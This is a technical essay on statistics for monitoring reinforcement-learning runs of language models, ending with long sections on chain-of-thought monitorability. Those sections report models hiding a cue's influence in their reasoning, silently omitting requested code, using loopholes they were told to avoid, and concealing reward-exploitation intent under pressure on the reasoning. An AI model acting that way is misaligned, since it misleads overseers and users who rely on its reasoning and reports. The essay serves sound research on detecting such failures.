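$$\text{pass@}k = 1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

With 2 correct answers in 16 attempts, pass@1 is 12.5% and pass@8 is 77%. Putting 12.5% into 1 − (1 − p)⁸ gives only 66%, because that formula is biased when p is an estimate.

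Pass@k can reveal that a model has become more reliable on some problems while losing the ability to solve others. Suppose a model solves each of 100 problems half the time, so pass@1 is 50% and pass@8 is above 99%. A later checkpoint always solves 60 of them and never solves the other 40. Pass@1 has risen to 60%, but pass@8 has fallen to 60%. An entropy bonus could mask this narrowing in the entropy curve by keeping filler words varied, but it would not affect pass@8.

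Making many attempts also gives the model more chances to guess correctly. If a problem has ten plausible answers and the model guesses among them at random, pass@8 is 57%. The statistic is therefore more informative on problems with many possible answers, or with a grader that also checks the working. Training optimizes the statistic directly if the reward depends on getting at least one success per group.

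Repeated attempts can also identify problems on which a working trainer should succeed. In *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025) sampled 40 answers to each problem in the MATH dataset and kept the 1,460 problems that their starting model solved between 20% and 80% of the time. They argue that a reliable algorithm should reach at least about 95% training accuracy on such a set. Ordinary GRPO peaked at 73% in one software framework and 84% in another before its accuracy fell, and the cause was numerical. This test detects broken updates well, but a run can pass it more easily if the grader accepts wrong answers.

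### Divergence from the starting model

To estimate KL divergence from the starting model, the trainer runs the frozen starting model over the current rollouts. With w as a token's starting probability divided by its current probability, a common estimate is the average over tokens of

$$w-\ln w-1$$

A token whose probability has risen from 0.15 to 0.30 contributes 0.19, and an unchanged token contributes nothing. Averaging −ln w is simpler, but positive and negative contributions can cancel. For example, two tokens with w of 0.8 and 1.25 average to zero with −ln w, but to 0.025 with the formula above.

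A jump in KL divergence can reveal a bad update, corrupted weights or a sudden change in style, but a steady rise is much less informative. *DAPO* drops the KL penalty because a model learning long reasoning can move far from its starting point, so a large value is normal in such runs. A small value doesn't rule out problems either, since KL divergence stayed bounded in the *Autorubric* run while the validation score fell by about a fifth.

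The NVIDIA run kept a small KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.0001, so training constantly penalized divergence from the reference model. The team found that the KL term could come to dominate the loss, so it periodically replaced the reference with a recent copy of the model in training. Each replacement resets the divergence to zero, however far the model has moved from its starting point. A team that does this should also log divergence from the original starting model, which needs one extra forward pass on a sample of rollouts.

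### Disagreement between the two engines

Most training systems sample rollouts with one program and compute gradients with another. The two load the same weights, but they add numbers in different orders and use different low-level code, so they assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. For each sampled token, the disagreement is

$$\delta=\ln p_{\text{train}}-\ln p_{\text{sample}}$$

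with both probabilities computed at the same weights. The mean of |δ| and a high percentile should have separate curves. In the *Zero-Mismatch Reference* experiments the mean was small, but |δ| came close to 1 for some tokens, which means that one engine gave the token 2.7 times the probability that the other did.

Small errors also add up over a response. If δ has a standard deviation of 0.01 and errors are independent, the sum over 8,000 tokens has a standard deviation of 0.89. Qi and colleagues found that the disagreement over whole responses grew with length under the bfloat16 number format and was about 24 times smaller under FP16. A length penalty lowers the whole-response figure without fixing the underlying errors, so a per-token figure is safer to monitor.

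The best evidence that such small errors matter comes from an experiment that removed them. *Zero-Mismatch Reference* introduces VeXact, a sampling engine whose probabilities match the trainer's bit for bit, and compares it with vLLM, a widely used engine. Each engine was used to train a 30-billion-parameter model with REINFORCE, which makes one update per batch and has no clipping that could confound the comparison. The vLLM run improved at first, then deteriorated after step 280 to the 0.067 validation reward quoted above, while the VeXact run reached 0.534. Since the engine was the only difference, numerical disagreement between the engine and the trainer can ruin a run on its own.

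A second experiment, with GRPO on a 1.7-billion-parameter model, shows why KL divergence is a poor substitute for measuring δ. The trainer recomputed the old probabilities of the sampled tokens with its own code. Training reward fell from about 0.87 to 0.40 in the first 650 steps, but for 700 steps the estimated KL divergence from the previous model (the one that sampled the batch) stayed near its value in the healthy VeXact run. Both probabilities in that estimate came from the trainer, so it did not include the sampling engine's errors. When the trainer used the probabilities reported by vLLM instead, the KL estimates rose noticeably.

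The team also checked whether updates had their intended effect. Over the first ten steps of a run on grade-school mathematics, 17.3% of tokens changed probability in the opposite direction to their advantage, compared with none when using VeXact. The zero is surprising because tokens share weights, so an update for one token affects others. It would be unwise to expect zero in general.

Qi and colleagues report that the disagreement grew before collapse in every algorithm that collapsed in their tests, and stayed bounded in stable runs. They call it a potential early-warning signal. The objective-level hacking experiment described earlier is consistent with this finding. Neither study reports how many false alarms a fixed threshold would raise.

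An asynchronous system adds another source of disagreement, because the sampler keeps using old weights while the trainer moves on. Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, separate the two sources exactly:

$$\ln\frac{p_{\text{now}}}{p_{\text{sample}}}=\underbrace{\ln\frac{p_{\text{now}}}{p_{\text{old}}}}_{\text{policy lag}}+\underbrace{\ln\frac{p_{\text{old}}}{p_{\text{sample}}}}_{\text{numerical discrepancy}}$$

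Here p_old is the probability the trainer computes with the weights the sampler used. If the probability is 0.40 with the trainer's current weights, 0.32 with the old weights and 0.31 in the sampler, the total log ratio of 0.255 is the sum of a lag of 0.223 and a discrepancy of 0.032.

The split is useful because the two parts need different remedies. Score centering is a correction that removes a bias in the update at each position. In 40-step runs on a 600-million-parameter model, it matched the 46.5% accuracy of on-policy training when the sampler used lower-precision numbers, but ended at 12.2% when the sampler had stale weights.

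Li, Zhou and Lan also track effective sample size as a share of all tokens, which measures how evenly weight is spread across them. In their stale-sampler test on a 1.7-billion-parameter model, this share dropped below one half at step 11. From that step, the difference between a run corrected by importance weighting and on-policy training was larger than the difference between two on-policy runs.

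Li, Zhou and Lan found that the numerical part stayed roughly constant. *Beyond Precision* (2026) argues that the size of engine disagreement depends on the weights training has reached, rather than being fixed, and that smaller updates suppress it. The two findings may be compatible, since Li, Zhou and Lan deliberately kept their runs short and measured before any collapse. It is reasonable to expect the numerical part to stay flat in a healthy run, so a rise needs an explanation. Lowering the learning rate may reduce the statistic without fixing the underlying cause.

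Engine disagreement can reveal several faults:

- a change of number format or low-level code, as in *MiniMax-M1* (2025), where reward would not grow until the team raised the precision of the output layer;
- a sampler that failed to load new weights;
- text that the system decodes and then splits into different tokens before training;
- a sampler that draws only from the most likely tokens but reports probabilities from the full distribution.

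*Defeating the trainer-generator* describes "phantom clipping", a side effect in which rounding makes the trainer clip tokens whose probabilities haven't really changed. This would raise the clip share at the first update, so each curve can be used to confirm the other.

Comparing the two engines does not reveal a corrupted reward, because they can agree perfectly while training pursues the wrong goal. The comparison can also miss problems in text it doesn't cover. Li, Zhou and Lan report collapses that a KL divergence measured on the sampler's own text did not detect. A likely reason is that a stale sampler rarely writes the passages in which the current model goes wrong. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the related point that corrections adjust the probability of the next token but not the probability of having reached that passage. Sampling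 a few hundred fresh rollouts with the current weights would cover the text that a stale sampler misses.

Many teams already act on engine disagreement, which turns it into a controlled statistic. One method rejects whole responses when their accumulated disagreement passes a threshold. If the code averages δ after the rejection, the curve stays low even when disagreement rises, so the share of rejected responses needs its own curve. Li, Zhou and Lan's method copies fresh weights to the sampler whenever effective sample size falls below one half, so its control effort is the number of copies per hundred steps.

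A better approach is to make the two engines' arithmetic identical, as vLLM's *IsoExec* (2026) does in the SkyRL training framework and VeXact does in verl. Any nonzero δ then indicates a bug, so the alarm needs no statistical threshold.

If the trainer already recomputes the old probabilities, measuring δ takes almost no extra compute. Otherwise it needs an extra forward pass, which Qi and colleagues estimate at about 25% of training compute, assuming that a backward pass takes twice as much compute as a forward pass. On that assumption, the extra pass is a quarter of the new total, or a third of the original total. Measuring δ on one batch in twenty reduces the added compute to below 2%.

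### Gradient norm

The gradient norm is the square root of the sum of squared gradients over all weights, so it measures how sensitive the loss on a batch is to small changes in the weights. Trainers often shrink the gradient when its norm exceeds a limit. The log should record the norm before shrinking, because the norm afterward never exceeds the limit.

Exploding gradients are easy to see. In a post, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) report four failed GRPO runs on a tool-using 14-billion-parameter model, in which gradient norms suddenly exploded after a period of stable learning. They have since corrected several of the post's derivations and figure readings. A gradient norm that becomes NaN (not a number) is also a useful alarm. In one of Qi and colleagues' runs, the norm became NaN after 1,200 steps, and no further updates took place.

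The gradient norm is less dependable as an early warning. In the GRPO run with recomputed probabilities, training reward began to fall before the gradient norm spiked. A fault can also fail to show up in the norm at all. If a bug flips the sign of every advantage, the gradient for the first update changes sign but keeps the same norm, leaving aside clipping, any KL penalty and any entropy bonus.

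A single gradient norm mostly reflects the largest gradients. In *MiniMax-M1*, individual gradients ranged from 10⁻¹⁸ to 10⁻⁵, and most were below 10⁻¹⁴. A billion gradients of 10⁻¹⁴ contribute less to the norm than one gradient of 10⁻⁵. Logging the norm by layer adds little overhead, and the output layer is worth plotting separately because *MiniMax-M1* reports that the main source of its precision error was there.

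### Repetition

A simple measure of repetition is the share of four-token sequences that have already appeared in the passage. Longer passages repeat more, so a team should compute the share over windows of fixed length. If the model loops through the same 50 tokens, only 50 of the 997 sequences in a 1,000-token window are distinct, and the repeated share is 95%. Ordinary mathematics also repeats symbols and phrases, so the threshold for flagging a loop has to come from healthy rollouts. The highest share in any window of a response is more informative than the average, because a loop often begins late.

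*Scaling Up RL* reports a sudden increase in response length in the third stage of its run, mainly because the model repeated its answers and failed to stop. The team then penalised responses that didn't end properly, and length fell modestly. If length had been strictly controlled from the start, the same repetition might have caused a much smaller increase. A direct measure of repetition would not rely on a jump in length to reveal the problem.

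A measure of exact repeats misses cases where the model repeats itself in new words. Once a team adds a repetition penalty or filters out looping rollouts, training targets this measure, and the model can lower it by paraphrasing.

### Refusal rate

The refusal rate is the share of prompts that the model declines to answer. It needs its own fixed set of prompts, because mathematics problems rarely prompt a refusal. The set should include harmless requests, which the model should answer, and harmful ones, which it should decline. Each type needs a separate rate, because a rise in refusals of harmless requests and a fall in refusals of harmful ones could cancel in a combined rate. With 500 harmless prompts, a rise from 2% to 5% is about 2.6 times the standard error of the difference.

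Testing at every checkpoint adds false alarms, just as watching more curves does. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) uses a sequential test, which controls the overall false-alarm rate however often someone checks the result. The test also has a tolerance, so it responds only to changes above a chosen size. It detected changes in toxicity and translation quality using hundreds of prompts. The case studies did not cover refusal rates, though these are a similar kind of quantity.

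Counting refusal phrases such as "I can't help with that" is easy, but it misses responses that seem to comply but are useless. The refusal rate is no longer an independent check if the training mix includes a safety reward.

### Testing whether two checkpoints write differently

The statistics so far each look for a change that someone has thought of in advance. A two-sample test instead asks whether two sets of responses could have come from the same model. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed one for customers who want to know whether a company is serving the model it claims to serve. It measures the similarity of two responses to the same prompt by counting the positions at which they have the same token. The test statistic is

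$$\text{similarity within A}+\text{similarity within B}-2\times\text{similarity between A and B}$$

where each term is an average over pairs. If both sets come from the same model, this should be near zero. To judge how large a value could arise by chance, one can shuffle the responses between the two sets many times and recompute it.

The test detected lower-precision and watermarked versions of a model with a median power of 77.4%, using 25 prompts and an average of 10 responses per prompt, each up to 50 tokens long. It also detected fine-tuning more than half the time after only 42 optimisation steps. Fine-tuning on code detectably changed how the model continued Wikipedia passages, so a training team can detect a change even with prompts unrelated to the training data. The experiments used ordinary fine-tuning, so the test's power on RLVR checkpoints is unknown.

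*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) needs even less text. It compares the average log-probabilities of the first token from two endpoints and tests the difference with the same kind of shuffling. In a training system, this method could check that every sampling server has loaded the intended weights.

However, a test of equality between two training checkpoints is uninformative, because training always changes the weights. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) states the hypothesis formally as θ₀ = θ₁, meaning that the weights have not changed. A team needs to know the size of the change, which Gao and colleagues' statistic estimates, and to have some idea of what has changed.

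A trained classifier can help a team detect whether two checkpoints produce different responses. The team samples responses to the same prompts from both checkpoints, trains a small model on half the prompts to predict which checkpoint produced each response, and measures its accuracy on the other half. Splitting by prompt prevents the classifier from memorising topics. If the checkpoints' responses are similar, accuracy is about 50%. On 2,000 test responses, an accuracy of 53% has a z-score of 2.7. The responses classified with the most confidence are good ones to read. A classifier built on word counts also shows which words it relies on.

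Such a classifier doesn't show whether a change is good. Useful learning may make checkpoints easier to tell apart than a fault does, so the classifier's accuracy means little without comparable pairs from healthy runs. It is also poor at detecting rare habits. If a word goes from appearing in 0.1% of responses to 0.275% and nothing else changes, even the best possible classifier would be right only 50.09% of the time. Distinguishing that from 50% at a z-score of 2.9 would take about 2.7 million test responses, far more than counting the word directly. If a team uses the classifier's output as a penalty to keep the model close to an earlier style, the classifier becomes part of the training objective.

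### OpenAI's goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a real case of a rare habit. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began to look for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for both words to be included in the search. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. These increases did not seem especially alarming at the time.

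With GPT-5.4, OpenAI and its users noticed a larger increase. A second analysis found that the words were concentrated in responses to people who had chosen the "Nerdy" personality, whose instructions asked for playful language. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". On average, a Nerdy response contained about 78 times as many mentions as other ChatGPT responses.

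OpenAI then used Codex, its coding agent, to compare how each reward scored reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" and outputs for the same task that did not. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality favoured the outputs with those words in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit.

Comparing outputs for the same task removes the effect of the topic, since a request for a fantasy story would otherwise account for both the goblins and the playful style. A team could compute the uplift for a prompt as

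$$\text{uplift}=\text{mean reward with the word}-\text{mean reward without it}$$

and average it over the prompts that have both kinds of rollout. If 3 of 16 rollouts contain the word and average 0.70, and the other 13 average 0.62, the uplift is 0.08. OpenAI doesn't say how many datasets it examined, but 21 is the smallest number that gives 76.2%. If the reward had no preference, 16 or more positive results out of 21 would occur by chance about 1.3% of the time, assuming that the datasets are independent.

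The comparison doesn't prove that the reward responded to the words themselves, because playful outputs may use words like "goblin" more often and also score higher for being playful. Replacing "goblin" with a neutral word and scoring the output again would separate the two explanations. Training would make the word more common in either case.

The habit also appeared without the Nerdy instructions, although the reward applied only with them. OpenAI tracked both conditions during training and found that mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in each. It concludes that the behaviour transferred, and describes a loop in which model outputs containing the habit enter later fine-tuning data and make the habit more common. The fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 contained many examples of it, as well as mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

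OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it used the words more than GPT-5.4 even though it never had that personality. OpenAI added an instruction to Codex to suppress the words.

According to OpenAI, no failing evaluation or spiking training metric pointed to the problem. OpenAI does not publish curves for average length or entropy, but the arithmetic suggests that neither would have revealed it. If an extra 0.175% of responses contain one more three-token word, average length rises by about 0.005 tokens. Even the total divergence from the earlier model would increase by only about 0.001 nats per response if nothing else changed.

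The case involved a reward for personality, whereas a verifiable reward comes from a program that checks answers. A verifiable reward can favour a habit in the same way if correct answers happen to contain it more often, so the comparison of rollouts also applies there.

### How many responses a word count needs

OpenAI gives relative increases only, so a worked example needs an assumed starting rate. Suppose "goblin" appears in 0.1% of responses before training. A 175% increase brings it to 0.275%. With n responses from each checkpoint, the z-score is

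$$z=\frac{p_2-p_1}{\sqrt{2\,\bar p\,(1-\bar p)/n}}$$

where p̄ is the average of the two rates. With 10,000 responses per checkpoint, the expected counts are 10 and 27.5, and z is about 2.9. That is convincing for a word someone had already chosen to check.

A monitor that checks every word needs a stricter threshold, because about 190 of 50,000 words would exceed a z-score of 2.9 by chance. Keeping the chance of any false alarm at 5% means allowing each word a false-alarm probability of one in a million, which corresponds to a z-score of about 4.9. The expected z-score reaches that level at roughly 30,000 responses per checkpoint, but because the counts vary, the monitor would still miss this increase about half the time. Detecting it 90% of the time takes about 47,000 responses.

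These figures assume independent responses, but the sixteen rollouts for one prompt often share vocabulary. A *DAPO* batch of 8,192 rollouts from 512 prompts therefore contains less information than 8,192 independent responses would. Counting the prompts with at least one mention is a cautious alternative.

Splitting the responses by system prompt means that far fewer need to be searched. If the overall rate is 0.275%, each response contains the word at most once, and OpenAI's shares apply, then the word appears in about 7% of Nerdy responses and 0.09% of the others. In a sample of 200 Nerdy responses, about 15 would contain the word, compared with an expected 0.2 at the old rate.

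Many words change frequency in a healthy run, and someone has to decide which changes matter. Combining the count with the reward uplift shortens the list. A word that becomes more common and is also associated with higher reward on the same prompts may indicate what training is reinforcing. This suggestion comes from the goblin case and still needs testing on other runs.

A word list becomes a target when a team filters or penalises the words on it. After OpenAI's filtering, a low goblin count shows mainly that the filter works, and the habit could continue with another creature. Counting all words, or families of related words, reduces that risk. No word count will detect a reasoning habit that has no distinctive vocabulary, so detecting one requires a monitor that reads the text.

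| Statistic | Fault it can catch | Cost | Known blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out gap | Memorised answers, exploits limited to training prompts | A regular evaluation, with a second grader | Faults that affect both sets equally |
| Pass@k | Loss of problems the model could once solve | 16 or more attempts per problem | Lucky guesses |
| Divergence from the starting model | Sudden large changes | A forward pass through the frozen model | Rare habits, and faults that look like normal learning |
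| Engine disagreement | Numerical faults, stale weights, token mismatches | Almost nothing if the trainer recomputes probabilities, otherwise an extra forward pass | Corrupted rewards |
| Gradient norm | Exploding or invalid updates | Almost nothing | Flipped rewards, and slow faults until late |
| Repetition | Loops and failures to stop | A scan of the text | Repetition in new words |
| Refusal rate | Lost or excessive caution | Several hundred extra prompts per check | Useless answers that aren't refusals |
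| Checkpoint classifier | Broad changes in style that nobody predicted | A few thousand responses and a small model | Rare habits |
| Word frequencies with reward uplift | Verbal habits that the reward favours | 30,000 to 47,000 responses per checkpoint in the example | Habits with no distinctive word |

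## Reading the chain of thought when its length is penalised

When the numbers look normal, the usual fallback is to have a person read a sample of rollouts or have a second language model read them. Most of the text is the chain of thought, the reasoning that comes before the answer, and a model that has learned to exploit a grader may describe the exploit there. But a length penalty acts on this same text, and *Monitoring Monitorability*, a 2025 OpenAI paper, lists such penalties among the reasons to expect chains of thought to become harder to monitor.

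A length penalty may discourage a model from explaining what influenced its answer, because the explanation uses tokens and adds no reward. Under a penalty of 0.0001 per token, a 20-token sentence saying why the model chose an answer lowers the reward by 0.002, and the answer is just as correct without it. But much of what a penalty removes is useless to a monitor. Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, asked a 7-billion-parameter model for the sum of 1 and 1. Before training with their length penalty, the model wrote more than a page about apples, number lines, Boolean algebra and the Peano axioms, and afterwards it wrote three sentences. Testing is therefore needed to tell whether a penalty hides anything important.

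### The hint test

The tester asks the model a multiple-choice question, then asks it again with a hint added, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is C. If the answer switches to C, the hint probably caused the switch. The tester keeps only these cases and measures how often the chain of thought acknowledges the hint's influence. If 5,000 questions produce 400 switches and the chain of thought acknowledges the hint's influence in 100 of them, the acknowledgement rate is 25%.

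Some answers would have switched anyway, because a model's answers vary from sample to sample. OpenAI's monitorability score allows for this. Let p₀ and p₁ be the probabilities of the hinted answer without and with the hint, and let f be the share of hinted answers for which a monitor, reading only the chain of thought, reports that the hint had an influence. The score is

$$\min\!\left(1,\ \frac{f}{(p_1-p_0)/p_1}\right)\times\sqrt{n_0\,n_1}$$

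where n₀ is the share of responses the monitor correctly leaves unflagged when there is no hint, and n₁ is the same share for responses that saw the hint but gave another answer. Suppose the hint raises the probability of the hinted answer from 20% to 50%. At least 60% of the hinted answers are then due to the hint. If the monitor flags 45% of them, the first factor is 0.75. With n₀ = 0.95 and n₁ = 0.90, the score is 0.69.

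In this example, the monitor already gets full credit for flagging 60% of the hinted answers. If the share it flags falls from 100% to 60%, the first factor stays at 1, so a team should log f as well as the score.

When questions are selected because the hint seemed to work, some will be ones where the answers varied by chance. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) released code for the score and most of their datasets in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, with a new filter that makes the estimates less sensitive to this noise. The score also depends on the monitor. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* describes evaluations designed to assess both the model and the monitor, so a team comparing checkpoints should keep the monitor and its prompt fixed.

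### Mentioning a hint and depending on it

The main dispute is over whether length penalties make models acknowledge hints more or less often. The February 2025 version of Arora and Zanette's paper deals with token savings and accuracy. In a 2026 write-up, *Side effects of length penalty in RL*, Luc Feron and a co-author from MATS, a mentoring programme for AI safety researchers, report that the paper also claims the penalty lowers faithfulness, based on a search for keywords such as "Stanford" and "professor". They themselves found that the penalty made models acknowledge hints more often.

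Much of the conflict comes from what they counted. The keyword search counts any mention of the hint. The MATS pair used a language model as judge and counted a response only if the reasoning gave the hint as a reason for the answer. A response that says the professor favours C, promises to reason independently and then settles on C counts as faithful under the first definition and unfaithful under the second. With invented numbers for 100 switched answers, both results can hold at once:

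| Chain of thought | Before the penalty | After the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't mention the hint | 40 | 55 |
| Mentions it but claims to reason independently | 40 | 10 |
| Gives it as a reason for the answer | 20 | 35 |

Mentions fall from 60 to 45, while admissions of dependence rise from 20 to 35.

The evidence for this explanation is good because the MATS pair tested Arora and Zanette's own trained models, so differences in training can't explain the disagreement. They reproduced the published rates with the keyword method, to within the 95% confidence interval for all but one checkpoint. When they used their own definition instead, the rate rose with the strength of the penalty across hint types.

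They also had to try the hint in several places to reproduce the earlier figures, because putting it at the start, middle or end of the prompt gave quite different rates. They mostly used the middle, which is more common in the literature and caused the most switches. An admission rate from one paper is therefore a poor baseline for a team that places its hints elsewhere.

A false claim of independence is worse for monitoring than the keyword count indicates, because it misleads the reader about the real cause. But even a mention that the model dismisses gives a reviewer something to follow up. It makes sense to log all three categories in the table.

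### Why admissions rose with compression

The MATS pair also trained Qwen3-4B and Nemotron-Nano-8B on mathematics, using Arora and Zanette's penalty and 2,400 of their prompts. They then ran the hint test on 5,000 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. The rate at which the models admitted depending on the hint rose roughly in line with compression, measured as the fall in median reasoning length on MATH-500.

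A simple explanation is that the untrained model's shorter responses were already more candid and training just made short responses more common. The test for this applied the untrained model's admission rate at each length to the trained model's mix of lengths. Suppose the untrained model admits dependence in 50% of short responses and 20% of long ones. If 30% of its responses are short, its overall rate is 29%. If training raises the short share to 80% and changes nothing else, the rate becomes 44%. If the observed rate were 66%, the change in length would leave 22 points of the 37-point increase (59%) unexplained.

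That is about the share for the most heavily penalised Qwen3-4B checkpoint. At a given length, the trained model was more likely than the original to mention relying on the hint. The calculation doesn't prove that length caused the other 41%. It also compares different sets of questions, because each checkpoint switches its answer on different ones.

They also asked the models whether the hint had been a significant input, then repeated the question in negated form to cancel any bias towards yes or no. The penalised model reported the hint's influence more often when its original reasoning had mentioned the hint. It also reported the influence more often than the original model when both were given the original model's reasoning. The pair have no convincing explanation for the increase, and they tested only small models. They cut Qwen3-4B's output to about 15% of its original length but could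 not shorten it much more without damaging the model's abilities.

### When shorter reasoning hides an influence

A later study gave less reason for optimism. In *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Olmo3-7B-Think with three kinds of length pressure: a hard token cap, L1's exact budgets and the group-relative formula from Kimi k1.5. They tested L1 at budgets of 512, 1,000 and 3,000 tokens.

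In one test, the prompt revealed a user's political views or other preferences, and a monitor had to judge from the model's reasoning whether these had changed its advice. No trained model scored more than 0.08 below its starting model, although training shortened the reasoning by up to 70%. The shortest chains of thought still opened with a summary of the user's profile.

In the other test, a medical question came with a sentence such as "Most of your colleagues believe that A is the correct answer", where A was wrong. The scores of most trained models fell by 0.1 or less, but with the 512-token budget all three fell by more than 0.2. Qwen3-4B's score fell from 0.87 to 0.62.

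The reasoning hid the cue's influence in two ways. With the 512-token budget, Qwen3-8B often left the cue out. The monitor judged that the model had ignored the cue in 40% of responses that gave the cued answer, compared with 6% before training. Qwen3-4B more often kept the cue but presented it as agreement with a clinical argument, as in "Colleagues correctly identify osteosarcoma (C) as the adverse effect". The share of such cases rose from 11% to 37%. A keyword search would count these responses as mentioning the cue, although their reasoning no longer presents it as the cause of the answer.

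Compression relative to the starting model predicted the loss better than absolute length did. Olmo3-7B-Think with the 512-token budget wrote longer reasoning than Qwen3-8B with the hard cap, but scored 0.49 against Qwen3-8B's 0.83. A team should therefore measure reasoning length as a fraction of the starting model's length on the same prompts, and rerun the hint test as that fraction falls. The correlation across settings was 0.68, so the fraction is only a rough guide.

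Compression alone can't explain why this result differs from that of the MATS study, which found more admissions at even greater compression. The studies also differ in their training problems (2,223 competition questions versus a broader mix), reward formulas, cues and scoring. Any of these could matter, and neither study varies them one at a time. For example, a cue that sounds like clinical evidence may be easier to work into an argument than a professor's opinion about an exam question.

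Lewis-Lim and colleagues summarise two other studies that also disagree with each other. Matt MacDermott and colleagues found no consistent effect from a penalty on word count, although their models learned to exploit the reward while reasoning in Chinese. Max Kaufmann and colleagues predicted that length penalties would reduce monitorability and confirmed this on toy tasks, using a penalty that applies only above a fixed length. Overall, the evidence is too mixed to assume that a length penalty either ruins the chain of thought or leaves it intact, so the effect still needs to be tested.

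An admission rate also doesn't measure how often a cue influences the answer. On Olmo3-7B-Think, training with the Kimi formula increased the effect of one medical cue on the probability of the cued answer from 0.25 to 0.39. If the model acknowledged the cue in 60% of influenced answers both before and after training, the number of influenced answers without an acknowledgement would still rise from about 10 to 16 per 100 questions.

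### Reasoning that no longer predicts the answer

A chain of thought can name the right factor and still be a poor guide to what the model will do. Lewis-Lim and colleagues measured this by asking other language models to predict the trained model's answer to a related question, first without its chain of thought and then with it. Faithfulness, in this sense, is the share of the possible improvement that the chain of thought provides:

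$$\frac{a_{\text{with}}-a_{\text{without}}}{1-a_{\text{without}}}$$

For the original Qwen3-8B, prediction accuracy rose from 68.3% to 77.8%, which is 30% of the possible improvement. Faithfulness fell significantly in 11 of the 15 combinations of model and length setting. In one of the other four, it rose from 29.8% to 33.1%, although the reasoning was 65% shorter.

Faithfulness fell mainly because the answers became less consistent. The original Olmo3-7B-Think predicted diabetes almost entirely from a patient's glucose level, and 99.4% of its repeated answers agreed with its most common answer for that patient. After training with a 1,000-token budget, agreement fell to 83.5% and faithfulness fell from 77% to 12%. Its reasoning still presented glucose as the main factor, so someone reading one rollout per question would see sensible medical reasoning and miss the change.

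Across all 15 combinations, the change in faithfulness had a correlation of 0.87 with the change in consistency and 0.46 with the change in reasoning length. This suggests adding consistency to the dashboard by sampling ten answers to each of a few hundred fixed questions and logging how often they agree. This requires little compute and no monitor model. Agreement can also rise because a model has settled on a wrong answer, so the dashboard should show accuracy as well.

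### Shortcuts that the reasoning doesn't mention

The MATS write-up gives two examples of shortcuts that differ in how visible they are. In the first, the model had to count the spelling mistakes in a text of about 2,500 tokens, which contained only one ("independant"). The original Qwen3-4B recited and checked each word, and got the answer right 94% of the time. After 100 training steps with a length penalty, accuracy fell to 84%. In half of the failures, the model had decided at the start to check whole paragraphs and then found no errors. With 100 attempts per model, the drop is about 2.3 standard errors, so it could be partly chance. The change of method was visible in the reasoning, and telling the model to work step by step restored the original method.

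The second task was to move a method out of a Python class and return the complete code. A more heavily penalised model often stopped writing the class just before the method's original position, leaving out the methods after it. A language model reading the chain of thought could not detect this because the reasoning never mentioned it. Reordering the code so that a later method needed editing restored performance fully. The model therefore omitted only code it would have copied unchanged, but the user had asked for all of it. A monitor should compare the answer with the request as well as read the reasoning.

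Controls other than length penalties may also affect candour. In a preliminary investigation at the UK AI Security Institute, Golechha, Black and Bloom told models about loopholes in a coding environment and asked them not to use the loopholes, but the models learned to use them anyway. The reasoning matched what the model did in the run without a KL penalty, but not in the run with one. With only one run of each kind, this result is mainly a reason to repeat the hint test after changing any control.

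### When a grader reads the reasoning by accident

A length penalty rewards shorter reasoning regardless of its content. A grader that reads the reasoning is more dangerous because it can reward or punish that content. Lewis-Lim and colleagues cite work by Bowen Baker and colleagues in which penalising signs of reward exploitation in the chain of thought led models to hide their intent and keep exploiting the reward.

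In 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had accidentally given graders access to the chains of thought in some of its reinforcement learning runs. These graders were language models that scored the rollouts, and their scores fed into the reward. OpenAI found the accident after building a system that detects such training automatically and using it to scan past runs. Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, saw an early draft of the disclosure. Its *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* discusses two of the models involved, GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Instant. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the grader with access to the chains of thought scored 1.5% of the rollouts.

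OpenAI concluded that the effect on monitorability was probably small. Graders that saw the reasoning agreed with graders that didn't about as often as two graders that didn't see it, given slightly different prompts, agreed with each other. The monitorability score stayed fairly constant over the relevant stages of training. OpenAI also reran the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found no effect on the score, but it did not rerun the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking. In separate experiments, OpenAI deliberately put various amounts of pressure on the reasoning, and the properties it measured did not change. All but one of these experiments had more affected samples than any of the released models.

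Redwood Research mostly agreed. Its reviewer wrote that the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the news would otherwise have caused, but argued that the evidence could miss a rare and important effect. If graders with slightly different prompts already disagree 3% of the time, the comparison can't rule out a 1% effect from seeing the reasoning. The reviewer imagined a model that mentions power-seeking goals in 0.1% of the affected rollouts and gets a lower reward each time. It could learn to stop mentioning them while the rest of its reasoning, and so its monitorability score, stayed the same. The reviewer put the chance that training had suppressed something like this at roughly 3%.

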